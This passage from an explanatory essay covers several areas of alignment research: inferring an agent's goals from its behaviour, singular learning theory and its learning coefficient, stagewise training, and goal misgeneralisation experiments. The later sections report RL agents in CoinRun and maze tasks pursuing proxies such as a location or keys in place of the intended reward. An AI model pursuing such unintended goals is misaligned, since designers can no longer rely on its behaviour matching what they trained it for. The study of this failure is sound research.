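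MEG is more practical because it doesn't require finding shortest programs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives algorithms for computing MEG with a known utility function or across a class of utility functions, and tests them in small experiments. When the utility function is unknown, the researcher has to choose the class. If that class is flexible enough to reward any sequence of moves, any predictable system would look goal-directed.

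Researchers applying these ideas to trained language models have mostly not tried to infer the models' goals. In 2025, Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind MEG, and other colleagues evaluated how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal given in the prompt. This measures effort on a known goal, not which goals a model already has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues would partly agree, since they present their probability as relative to an observer.

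### Mistakes and desires

Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour can reveal a utility function. Her score does rule out their most troubling alternatives to the true reward. A reward of zero everywhere scores about zero at best, because every policy does equally well on it. The opposite of the true reward scores badly, because almost every policy does better on it than the agent's own. Simplicity alone could not exclude these rewards. The score excludes them mainly by requiring that agents succeed at what they want, which is a mild normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need.

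The score is less helpful for telling mistakes from desires. In the example, the mouse's wrong turn at junction 7 might be an error or a wish to avoid the cheese there, and the two explanations differ by only 2 bits. More data may not settle the matter, because systematic mistakes are easy to describe. Suppose the mouse takes the wrong branch at five junctions, and those are the only dark ones. In the coin-toss version, "reach the cheese" then scores −0.4. "Reach the cheese in the light and avoid it in the dark" might take 10 bits to describe and would score 10, making it more than a thousand times as likely, even though the mouse may just see badly in the dark.

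Switching to shortest programs doesn't remove the problem. An exception makes the utility function longer, but it also makes the shortest program that satisfies it longer by about the same amount, so adding it barely lowers the overall score. Kosoy's full measure also allows explanations based on the mouse's beliefs, such as that it expects cheese on the other side in the dark, but the score gives no clear reason to prefer them. Similarly, "wants to smoke in company and to stay healthy otherwise" is a short description that fits the smoker's behaviour better than "wants to be healthy but gives in".

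Even a perfect agent's behavior would not fully determine its utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must agree locally, up to a change of scale. A commenter asked whether one could alter the utility function far from anything the agent does, and Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture "obviously false" as stated. If the agent never takes some action, one can set the utility of everything that would follow it to zero without changing the ideal policy. She suggests that a modified conjecture might be true. This matters for her plan because a more capable AI might well open up options that the user would never have reached alone.

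### Programming languages and computing time

Description lengths depend on the programming language here too. Changing the language changes Kosoy's agency measure by at most a constant, but even a small constant can change which utility function scores highest. If the words "but avoid it at" took 0 bits instead of 2, the goal with the exception at junction 7 would have a weight of 819, compared with 780 for plain cheese. Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be unstable for a rock, which has no natural goal, and hopes that it becomes stable for strongly agent-like policies, but nobody has shown that people are agent-like enough.

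No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the score is also uncomputable. We could approximate it, but even the exact score would give strange results. A short program can play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, though it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Since the rules of chess take up much of that program and also much of the description of the goal, a perfect chess player would get a low score. A commenter raised this objection in general form, and Kosoy replied that she was well aware of it and regards the version without limits on computing as a toy model. A realistic version would penalize computing time as well as length. AlphaGo's network would then probably score well, since the short program that matches it would be far too slow.

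Orseau and colleagues met a related problem. If devices can be any program, one of them can contain full instructions for computing what an agent would do, so the advantage of describing something as an agent is never more than the length of those instructions. Penalising devices for computing time fixes this, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalised. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the complexity of goals. This is reasonable, but what counts as an agent then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

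### Whether people have a utility function

This approach assumes that the user has a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that we can model human behaviour well as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences. The smoker's conflicting choices are an everyday example of the difficulty.

Kosoy finds the evidence from behavioural economics unconvincing. She suspects that much of it doesn't replicate, and she points out that people who learn about their biases tend to recognise them as irrational and correct them. In her view, this suggests that the biases are not a basic fact about what people want. The reply works well for someone who stops letting an irrelevant number influence a price, but less well for the smoker, who already knows about the conflict and smokes anyway.

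Kosoy is more flexible about people who seem to contain several agents or whose preferences change over time. She would extend the theory if necessary, but suspects that these agents might cooperate well enough to behave as one. She starts with the simplest model and abandons it only once she understands it well and can see that it fails.

Her deeper argument is that alignment presupposes values. When we ask whether an AI is good or safe for us, we already treat ourselves as having fairly well-defined values, so we can't object to a theory of alignment for doing the same. She compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it isn't perfectly well defined, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison holds when the vagueness makes little practical difference. Counting a few more particles barely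 moves the sun's centre of mass. But an AI that counts the smoker's craving among her values might hand her a cigarette, while one that counts it as a mistake might hide the packet.

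## How singular learning theory predicts which solution is learned

Kosoy's score is used to find the goal that best explains a finished program. Singular learning theory (SLT) instead starts with a model and its training data, and predicts which of the many possible solutions a learner will tend to learn. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory and proved its central results for Bayesian learners. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, and researchers still dispute how far the results apply to them.

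### A model with too many right answers

The taxi program predicted a fare as w times the distance. Suppose we replace w with two parameters, a and b, so that the predicted fare for a distance x is

f(x) = abx

If the true rate is 3 euros a kilometre, the settings (a = 1, b = 3), (a = 1.5, b = 2) and (a = −1, b = −3) are all perfect. They give the same function, so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data. On a graph of b against a, the perfect settings form a curve.

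A model is regular if each function it can produce comes from only one setting of the parameters, and if every small change to the parameters has a measurable effect on its predictions. Other models are singular, including neural networks. For example, many networks contain neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a neuron and halving the weights coming out does not change the network's behaviour.

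A Bayesian learner doesn't choose a single setting. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over all the settings, and then reweights each one by how well it predicted the data. After n examples, the new distribution, called the posterior, is

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × e^(−nL_n(w))

where w now stands for all the parameters and L_n(w) is the average loss on the n examples. In the one-parameter taxi program, the loss near the best rate is a parabola. The posterior is therefore a bell curve centred on 3, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Much of classical statistics relies on this picture. With f(x) = abx, the posterior is a ridge that follows the whole curve of perfect settings. More data make the ridge thinner but no shorter, so no bell curve describes it.

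Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a more extreme case. In our example, it corresponds to the city making its taxis free, so the true rate is 0 and the extra loss from a wrong setting is proportional to a²b². The perfect settings now form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and the loss has no curvature in any direction where they cross. If a and b can each range from −1 to 1, the settings with a²b² below 0.0001 cover an area of 0.224. With the regular loss a² + b², the settings below the same threshold cover only 0.0003. The area of good settings is therefore about 700 times as large for the singular model, though both models have two parameters.

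### Measuring complexity by shrinking volume

The amount of room depends on the tolerance, so SLT uses the rate at which the room shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

with an extra logarithmic factor in some cases, such as a²b². The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Watanabe had defined it for a whole model, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

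If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Length of the interval for w² | Length of the interval for w⁴ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval for w² by a factor of 100 and the interval for w⁴ by a factor of 10. A learner therefore needs less precision to stay near the solution with the lower λ, here the one for w⁴, and that solution is simpler in SLT's sense.

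In a regular model, each parameter adds 1/2 to λ, so a model with d parameters has a λ of d/2. The taxi model f(x) = abx has two parameters, but its λ is 1/2 when the true rate is 3, because only the product ab matters. Doubling λ gives an effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when we halve an already small tolerance for extra loss. If λ is 10, each halving leaves about a thousandth of the volume of parameters within the tolerance. λ stays the same when we rescale the parameters, unlike older measures based on how sharply the loss curves.

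### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner's confidence in a solution is the total posterior probability in the region around it. The free energy F_n is the negative logarithm of that total, before dividing by a constant that all regions share. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the most probability. Watanabe showed that

F_n = nL_n(w) + λ log n + lower-order terms

where w is the best setting in the region and the logarithm is natural. The first part measures error. We can see roughly where λ log n comes from by asking which settings still matter after n examples. If a setting's loss is above the minimum by much more than 1/n, the factor e^(−nL_n) has removed nearly all its weight. What remains is a region of volume about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

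The theorem requires that the loss is smooth enough and that the data doesn't vary too much. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the second condition is for real data. If the model can also reproduce the source of the data exactly, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new cases is about λ/n, or 0.001 when λ is 10 and there are n = 10,000 examples. Solutions with a lower λ, which are simpler in this sense, therefore generalise better.

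Because n grows faster than log n, more data can change which solution the learner prefers. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 15. If we ignore the lower-order terms, they have equal free energy when

0.11n + 10 log n = 0.10n + 15 log n

or n / log n = 500, which happens at about n = 4,170.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Share of probability on A |
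|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 179.1 | 203.6 | almost 100% |
| 4,000 | 522.9 | 524.4 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 635.2 | 627.8 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 1,192.1 | 1,138.2 | almost 0% |

Nearly all the probability moves from A to B between 4,000 and 5,000 examples, even though neither solution changes. This is a Bayesian phase transition. Exactly where it happens depends on the terms we ignored. If they favoured A by 3 units of free energy, the transition would happen at about n = 4,510.

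If A and B had the same loss, there would be no switch. The odds in favour of A would be n^5 to one, or 10 billion to one after 100 examples. This case matters most for inferring values, and the formula predicts which solution is learned, at least for a Bayesian learner with enough data.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Their program starts at the trained parameters, w*, and takes thousands of small steps. Each step adds random noise to a push downhill on the loss and a pull back towards w*. The program records the loss as it goes and calculates

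estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If many parameters near w* have almost the same loss as w*, sampling around it barely raises the loss and the estimate is low. Suppose n is 10,000, the loss at w* is 0.100 and the samples average 0.112. Multiplying the increase of 0.012 by n / log n, which is 1,086, gives an estimate of about 13. For losses of exactly w² and w⁴, ideal sampling without the pull toward w* gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

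Real sampling is less reliable. If the steps are too small or too few, the program stays too close to w* and underestimates λ. If the steps are too large, it becomes unstable and overestimates λ or breaks down. If the pull towards w* is too strong, it outweighs the effect of the loss's shape. If the pull is too weak, the program may move into a region with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend waiting until the loss levels off before recording it, and in their tests they discarded the first 90% of the samples.

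λ also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower λ but never raise it, because the simplest solution inside determines the value. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that replacing the sharp boundary with a gentle pull towards the centre leaves λ unchanged.

They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. These networks are too simple to be useful, but mathematicians know their exact learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks, the true value is unknown, which makes it hard to judge whether the sampling has run long enough. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes this problem and gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly,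 but only for models with two parameters.

Comparisons between similar networks may still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The settings that gave better accuracy on new images also gave lower estimates of λ. Training loss could not distinguish these settings because it fell to zero in most runs.

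### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

The clock arithmetic in the project that changed Baker's mind is called modular addition. On a clock with p = 12 hours, 9 plus 5 is 2. A network can memorise the answers or learn a method that works for every pair. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Rimsky and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the learning coefficient of both kinds of solution. They define the coefficient as twice λ, so that it counts effective parameters.

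For networks that had learned to add, the estimate was almost exactly proportional to p, at about 8p. The researchers had calculated that the simplest solution would need 4p, and they suggest that the networks combined at least two copies of the basic method. The number of copies made surprisingly little difference to the estimate. When p was 53, networks contained between four and seven copies, but their estimates were all within about 10% of each other.

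For comparison, Rimsky and Vaintrob trained networks on random tables with no pattern to learn. Apart from a constant, the estimate for these networks was close to 0.8p², which is the number of answers the network had to memorise, since it trained on 80% of the table. When p is 25, the two formulas give about 500 for memorising and 200 for adding. However, they trust the memorisation results only up to p = 25, where the networks could still fit the data well.

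They also estimated λ during training and found that it closely tracked the loss on new pairs, although the estimate uses only training data. A commenter on their post could not tell from the curve where generalisation began, and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the rise in λ.

Networks learning modular addition often fit their training data early but generalise only much later, and quite suddenly, which researchers call grokking. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) averaged 100 runs on addition modulo 53. Accuracy on the training data quickly reached its maximum. The estimated learning coefficient λ rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on new pairs of numbers climbed. This fits the free energy formula, which implies that training should favour the solution with the lower λ when two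 solutions have about the same training loss.

Cullen and colleagues measured a lower λ for the solution that adds than for the one that memorises, but their formulas give the opposite order. For a network with K hidden neurons that has learned to add, they derive a typical λ of ½K(3p − 1). With 1,024 neurons and p at 53, that is 80,896, only 0.6% below the value for a regular model of the same size. Their formula for memorising gives at most 27,136. These two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out most of the parameters. They also warn that trained networks may have a lower λ than the typical value. They have therefore observed the fall in λ, but their formulas don't yet explain it.

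The two studies' results also differ on how the final λ changes with network size. Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to width, while Rimsky and Vaintrob found only a slight increase in larger networks. This may be because the architectures differ.

### Stages in the training of larger networks

Chen and colleagues did an early test in 2023 on a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions, for example, it can arrange five features as the corners of a pentagon. The features interfere a little, but this matters only when several are active at once. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, recount that both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched rapidly between such arrangements in these networks, and that the estimated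 λ jumped when they switched. Lau and colleagues add that the loss fell in steps while λ rose in steps, the same pattern as in the switch from A to B.

Hoogland and colleagues then looked for stages in two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout its training and drew a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, which gave five stages. They examined what the model had learned in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

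In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth stages, it built an induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. If the unusual name "Ada Quill" occurs early in a story, a model with this circuit will predict "Quill" when "Ada" appears again. The parts that look back at the previous token formed in the third stage, and the parts that use this information to find the earlier passage formed in the fourth.

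The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters. It read example pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. It first learned the best guess that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of rules that were common in its training. In this network, standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries between the stages.

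Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starting points. They call the results preliminary evidence of a link between λ and development. However, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The estimator still gave stable numbers during training, but it is less certain what they measure.

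A network's performance can change suddenly even if no single part of it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments in which many parts of a network gradually became better at induction, and their contributions added up to a sharp improvement in the whole. A transition can therefore show us when to look for a new disposition without showing us where in the network it is.

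### Tests of the theory's scaling predictions

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (December 2025), Lakkapragada tried to predict when transitions happen and how λ changes with task difficulty.

He borrowed an idea from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. If learning is similar, a larger drop in free energy should bring a faster transition. He trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. Larger drops were weakly correlated with faster transitions. In 60 toy models of superposition, the trend went the other way, and it reversed again when he used a different method to detect the transitions, so he judged that test inconclusive. The chemical analogy is an addition to SLT, so its failure would not count against Watanabe's theorem. In chemistry, the speed depends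 on the height of the barrier that a reaction has to cross, but he could measure only the difference in free energy between the start and end of the transition.

The tests of λ itself went better. A network that multiplies a 100-dimensional input by two matrices, with r dimensions in between, should have

λ = ½r(200 − r) = 100r − 0.5r²

Lakkapragada's estimates followed the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which have the right shape but coefficients about 13–14% too small. For a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the estimate rose almost perfectly in line with the number of dimensions in the data, but there was no theoretical value to compare it with.

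The most revealing result was that the estimates of λ for polynomials were too low. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model, so λ should be about d/2. A likely explanation is that the estimator treated parameters with a tiny effect as if they had none. High powers of small numbers are almost zero. At x = 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰, so its coefficient could change enormously with almost no effect on the output. Lakkapragada also used only 500 data points for polynomials with up to about 1,000 coefficients. He suggests instead that different polynomials become the same function when x is limited to a short interval, but this is impossible because two different polynomials can agree only at a finite number of points.

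### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner compares every region of parameter space at once, however far apart they are. Gradient descent starts at one point and moves downhill in small steps, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. The formula also describes learning as the number of examples grows, while a training run usually takes many steps on a fixed set of data. In the example with solutions A and B, the Bayesian learner switches at 4,170 examples, but we can't infer from this at which training step a network would switch, or whether it would switch at all.

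There are reasons to expect some connection between ordinary training and Bayesian inference. Ordinary training uses small random batches of data, which makes its steps noisy. Cullen and colleagues cite work showing that, with a constant step size, such training often resembles sampling from a version of the posterior. Levine mentions a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. The experiments with toy models and ResNet18 also suggest a connection. But a resemblance in some conditions does not guarantee that both methods choose the same solution, and Levine calls the connection a central open question. Elliott and colleagues, who extend SLT to agents trained by reward, describe SLT's link to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture.

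Cullen and colleagues use the learning coefficient λ to rank the solutions that fit the data, and use the dynamics of training to explain when a network moves between them. Splitting the problem this way is sensible, but predicting what a network will learn requires both parts.

Deep linear networks show what the missing part might look like. Levine describes a result by Saxe and colleagues, who solved the equations of gradient descent for these networks exactly. Starting from small parameters, the network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, with a long plateau before each. The strength a of a pattern in the network grows according to

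τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the pattern's strength in the data and τ sets the speed of learning. Growth is very slow while a is near zero, then fast, and stops when a reaches s. This gives the order and timing of what the network learns without any appeal to free energy. On the plateaus, the network sits at a point from which the loss still falls in some directions, and there the usual definition of λ breaks down. Levine proposes, as an open problem, finding a suitable replacement and testing whether it rises each time the loss falls.

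### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob warns of large errors in the formula at finite data, so even a true Bayesian learner may not follow it in practice. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy could grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

He also objects that the theorem needs exact singularities, which almost any imperfection destroys. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² strictly has λ = 1/2, because the second term is larger when w is very small. But at any tolerance well above 0.00000001, the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. A Bayesian learner would need around 100 million examples before λ = 1/2 described its behaviour. A model with many parameters may have imperfections of every size, in which case no single λ describes the learner over a useful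 range of dataset sizes.

One of Vaintrob's two examples is a version of modular addition for which other researchers calculated the free energy by a method from physics and confirmed it by experiment. In effect, each neuron's weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the errors of many neurons average out. The free energy therefore depends on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, not on the volume around any singularity.

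His other example, which he considers particularly damning, concerns splitting a matrix from a real network into a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives an interesting answer if some of the patterns in the matrix have a strength of exactly zero and the rest are clearly stronger. In real networks, the strengths fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th strongest pattern, with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no clear point beyond which the patterns can be treated as zero. If α is 0.4, the 100th pattern has 16% of the strength of the first, and the 1,000th has 6%. He reports that the formula then gets even the general form of the free energy wrong.

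One reply is that worst cases are often rare, as Vaintrob acknowledges. Lau and colleagues accurately estimated λ for networks with about 100 million parameters using only a million examples, which is far from exponentially many. But they generated those examples from networks of the same kind, so the model could reproduce the data exactly and the singularities were real. Vaintrob's objection concerns networks that can't reproduce their data exactly.

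A better defence separates the measurement from the theorem. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², an estimate based on 10,000 examples would be close to 1/4, which is wrong for unlimited data but accurately describes how the learner behaves with 10,000 examples. The polynomial results probably have a similar explanation. Vaintrob thinks highly of many experiments labelled SLT, including measurements of how networks respond to changes in their training data. He would describe them in the language of physics, as measurements of free energy or heat capacity, and stop treating them as confirmation of the theory of singularities. If he is right, researchers can still use the estimator to compare solutions and notice transitions, but they lose the theorem that would have let them predict the results in advance, and Baker's plan needs those predictions.

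### Complexity and purpose

A low λ means that a solution is easy for a particular architecture to represent, which can differ from being simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct an example with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function that returns its input, and f₂ is a huge table of random numbers. Near w = 0, where the model gives f₂, changing w has almost no effect, and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it gives f₁, λ is 1/2. Solutions with lower λ are favored, so this model is more likely to learn the random table. Joar Skalse objected that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions, and Lau and colleagues agree. They think the example is contrived and hope that λ tracks a more general kind of simplicity in real networks, but nobody has shown that it does.

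Predicting which of two particular solutions a network will learn is hard, even when the network is tiny. Levine poses the mouse's problem in one dimension, with a coin that is always at the right-hand end during training. Nobody can yet calculate how often gradient descent will produce a network with two hidden neurons that seeks the coin rather than one that just moves right.

λ measures how complex a solution is. Knowing it for both solutions might help with that prediction, but would not be enough to tell which solution is which. Suppose a network sorts objects using one number for colour and another for shape, and every object in training is either a red circle or a green square. The network can sort them by colour or by shape. If the two numbers always match in training, swapping the connections from the two inputs turns one solution into the other without changing any training prediction.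 Both solutions therefore have the same loss and the same λ, but they would sort a red square differently.

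## What the theory says about agents trained by reward

Watanabe proved his formula for a learner that predicts data from a fixed source. An agent trained by reward has no right answers to predict, and its own choices determine what data it gets. A mouse that always runs left never finds out what is on the right. Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to this kind of learner, under certain conditions. They then tested whether the mouse in the grid learns in stages, as the formula suggests it should.

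### From reward to probability

A Bayesian learner normally favours parameters that gave the observed data a high probability. A reward is not a probability, so Elliott and colleagues convert it with a rule from control theory:

probability ∝ e^(−cost)

Each episode's regret, measured from its starting position, determines its weight. In the earlier example, with cheese five steps away, the shortest path has no regret and a weight of 1, while reaching the cheese at step 12 has a regret of 0.342 and a weight of 0.71. Weights multiply across episodes, so after 100 such episodes the policy that takes the shortest path would have about 700 trillion times the weight of the slower one.

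Elliott and colleagues justify the exponential by adapting an argument by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker. The learner should reach the same conclusion whether it updates on two episodes in turn or on their combined cost, and only the exponential rule meets this requirement. The argument doesn't determine the units of reward, though. If the reward for the cheese were 10 instead of 1, the best policy would be the same, but every cost would be ten times as large and the learner would give up bad policies much sooner. Language models' pre-training loss doesn't have this problem, because it is already the negative logarithm of a probability.

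The learner also has to judge policies it isn't following, using episodes that other policies produced, such as its own earlier versions. Suppose the cheese is to the left of a junction and turning right costs 0.3. An early policy turned right in 50 of 100 episodes, so its average regret was 0.15. We want to know how a policy that turns right only 10% of the time would do. Right turns are a fifth as common under the new policy, so we multiply the cost of each one by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The average over the same 100 episodes falls to 0.03, which is what the new policy would really lose. In general, the estimated regret of parameters w is

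G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ g(τ_i) × q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)

where τ_i is the i-th episode, g(τ_i) is its regret, w_i stands for the parameters that produced it, and q is the probability of the episode under each set of parameters.

We can calculate the ratio without knowing how the environment works, because the environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities and cancels out. This leaves a product of one ratio for each move, which can become enormous. If the new policy were twice as likely to make each of 64 moves, that one episode would count 2^64 times, or about 18 billion billion. The theorem allows us to use old episodes, but Elliott and colleagues estimated λ from fresh ones generated with the parameters they were testing, which typically gives less variable results.

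### The formula and its conditions

With these changes, the free energy of a region around a solution w has the same form as before:

F_n = nG_n(w) + λ log n + lower-order terms

Now n is the number of episodes, G_n is the estimated regret, and λ, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures complexity using regret instead of loss. Estimating λ requires only differences in regret, so the best possible return, which is usually unknown, cancels out. As before, a learner with little data may favor the simpler solution, which here can be a policy with a lower return.

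The main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. Deterministic environments satisfy this if some setting of the parameters gives an optimal policy. A gamble can violate it. Suppose the mouse can eat a piece of cheese worth 1 or open a box that holds 3 pieces half the time and is otherwise empty. Opening the box is the best policy, with an expected return of 1.5, but when the box holds cheese the mouse gets 3, so its regret is −1.5. Elliott and colleagues' original version of this assumption contained an error, which they corrected after Edmund Lau found it.

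Training can also settle on a suboptimal policy, if no small change to the parameters improves it. For such a policy, the formula also requires that the noise in comparing the policy with its neighbours shrink along with the difference in their regret. Optimal policies meet this condition automatically, but for suboptimal ones someone has to verify it case by case. This is inconvenient, because a policy that fails to do what its designers wanted will often be suboptimal.

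### Three stages on the way to the cheese

In the experiment, the cheese appears in a random cell of the 11-by-11 grid with probability α, and otherwise in the top-left corner. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. Most runs went through the same three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
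| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

In phase 1, the mouse eventually reaches the corner but wastes moves by bumping into walls. In phase 2, it wastes no moves on the way to the corner, and it also finds any cheese that lies above it, to its left, or both. If the cheese is in a random cell, the mouse finds it 29% of the time. The mouse goes down or right to reach the cheese only in phase 3.

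Regret stayed roughly level within each phase. Between phases, it dropped quickly while the estimated λ jumped. As predicted, the policies went from simple ones with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In the 23 runs that had all three phases, a straight line relating estimated λ to regret fitted the phases badly, so the estimate was not just an inverted measure of regret. The overall size of the network's weights rose steadily, without steps.

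Elliott and colleagues also estimated λ using only grids with the cheese in the corner. On these grids, the mouse behaves perfectly in both phase 2 and phase 3, so its regret is the same in both. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when the network moved from one phase to the other. This is encouraging evidence that one could detect a change in what an agent pursues without putting it in a situation where the change matters. But these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, and a spike doesn't show what the new policy pursues.

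The estimate also drifted down during phase 3, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was producing simpler representations of the same policy.

The phases the network went through while learning to reach the cheese depended on the discount factor, γ. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the network skipped phase 2. With a higher γ, delay reduces the mouse's return less, so the mouse loses little by wandering and gains less from perfecting its route to the corner. Two agents with the same final policy can therefore have learned it in different ways.

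### Agents that learn the wrong goal

When α is 0, nothing in training moves the mouse past the corner-seeking stage, so it still goes to the corner if we then move the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent dodged as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

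An agent can also fail a new test because it can no longer act competently. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues used the comparison of agents and devices. In a small grid, the probability that a path came from an agent was 99.99% for a path that led to the goal's old location and 6.7% for one that got stuck.

The CoinRun agent had a policy and a value function. The value function gave its highest estimates at the wall where each level ended, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot with the highest estimate. This agent valued the wall if we define its values by the value function, and going right if we define them by its choices. It did not value the coin under either definition, even though the coin was the only thing that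 had ever earned it a reward.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such proxies because they are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent earns a reward for opening chests, each of which needs a key. An agent trained where keys were scarce went out of its way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half of them were useless. The researchers also tested colour against shape, which SLT could not separate in the symmetrical example of circles and squares. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Unlike in the circles and squares example, colour and shape are not interchangeable in real images, so one may well be easier for a network to use.

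More varied training helps, but the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find the coin anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. Mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a growing region near one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built another maze task for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which Elliott and colleagues later simplified by removing the inner walls. With standard training, the mouse kept misgeneralising until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. When the misleading cue was a dish under the cheese,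 separating the two in about 1% of the mazes was enough.

### When a simpler policy beats a better one

We can use the free energy formula to work out when a Bayesian learner would prefer the unintended policy. Let policy 1 be simple and unintended, and policy 2 complex and intended. Write δG for the extra regret of policy 1 and δλ for the extra complexity of policy 2. Ignoring the lower-order terms, the difference in free energy is

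F₁ − F₂ = nδG − δλ log n

The learner prefers policy 1 when this is negative, which means

δλ > (n / log n) δG

For the mouse, let policy 1 be the corner-seeking policy of phase 2, and policy 2 the cheese-seeking policy of phase 3. The measured averages give a δλ of 328.7 − 126.2, or 202.5. If the cheese is in a random cell and γ is 0.98, an ideal cheese-seeker earns 0.882 on average and an ideal corner-seeker earns 0.260. They earn the same when the cheese is in the corner, so δG is 0.622 times α. If δλ does not depend on α, we can calculate how many episodes the learner needs before it prefers to seek cheese.

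| Share of episodes with randomly placed cheese (α) | Extra regret of seeking the corner | Episodes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.373 | 4,570 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 33,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 421,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00062 | 5.0 million |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

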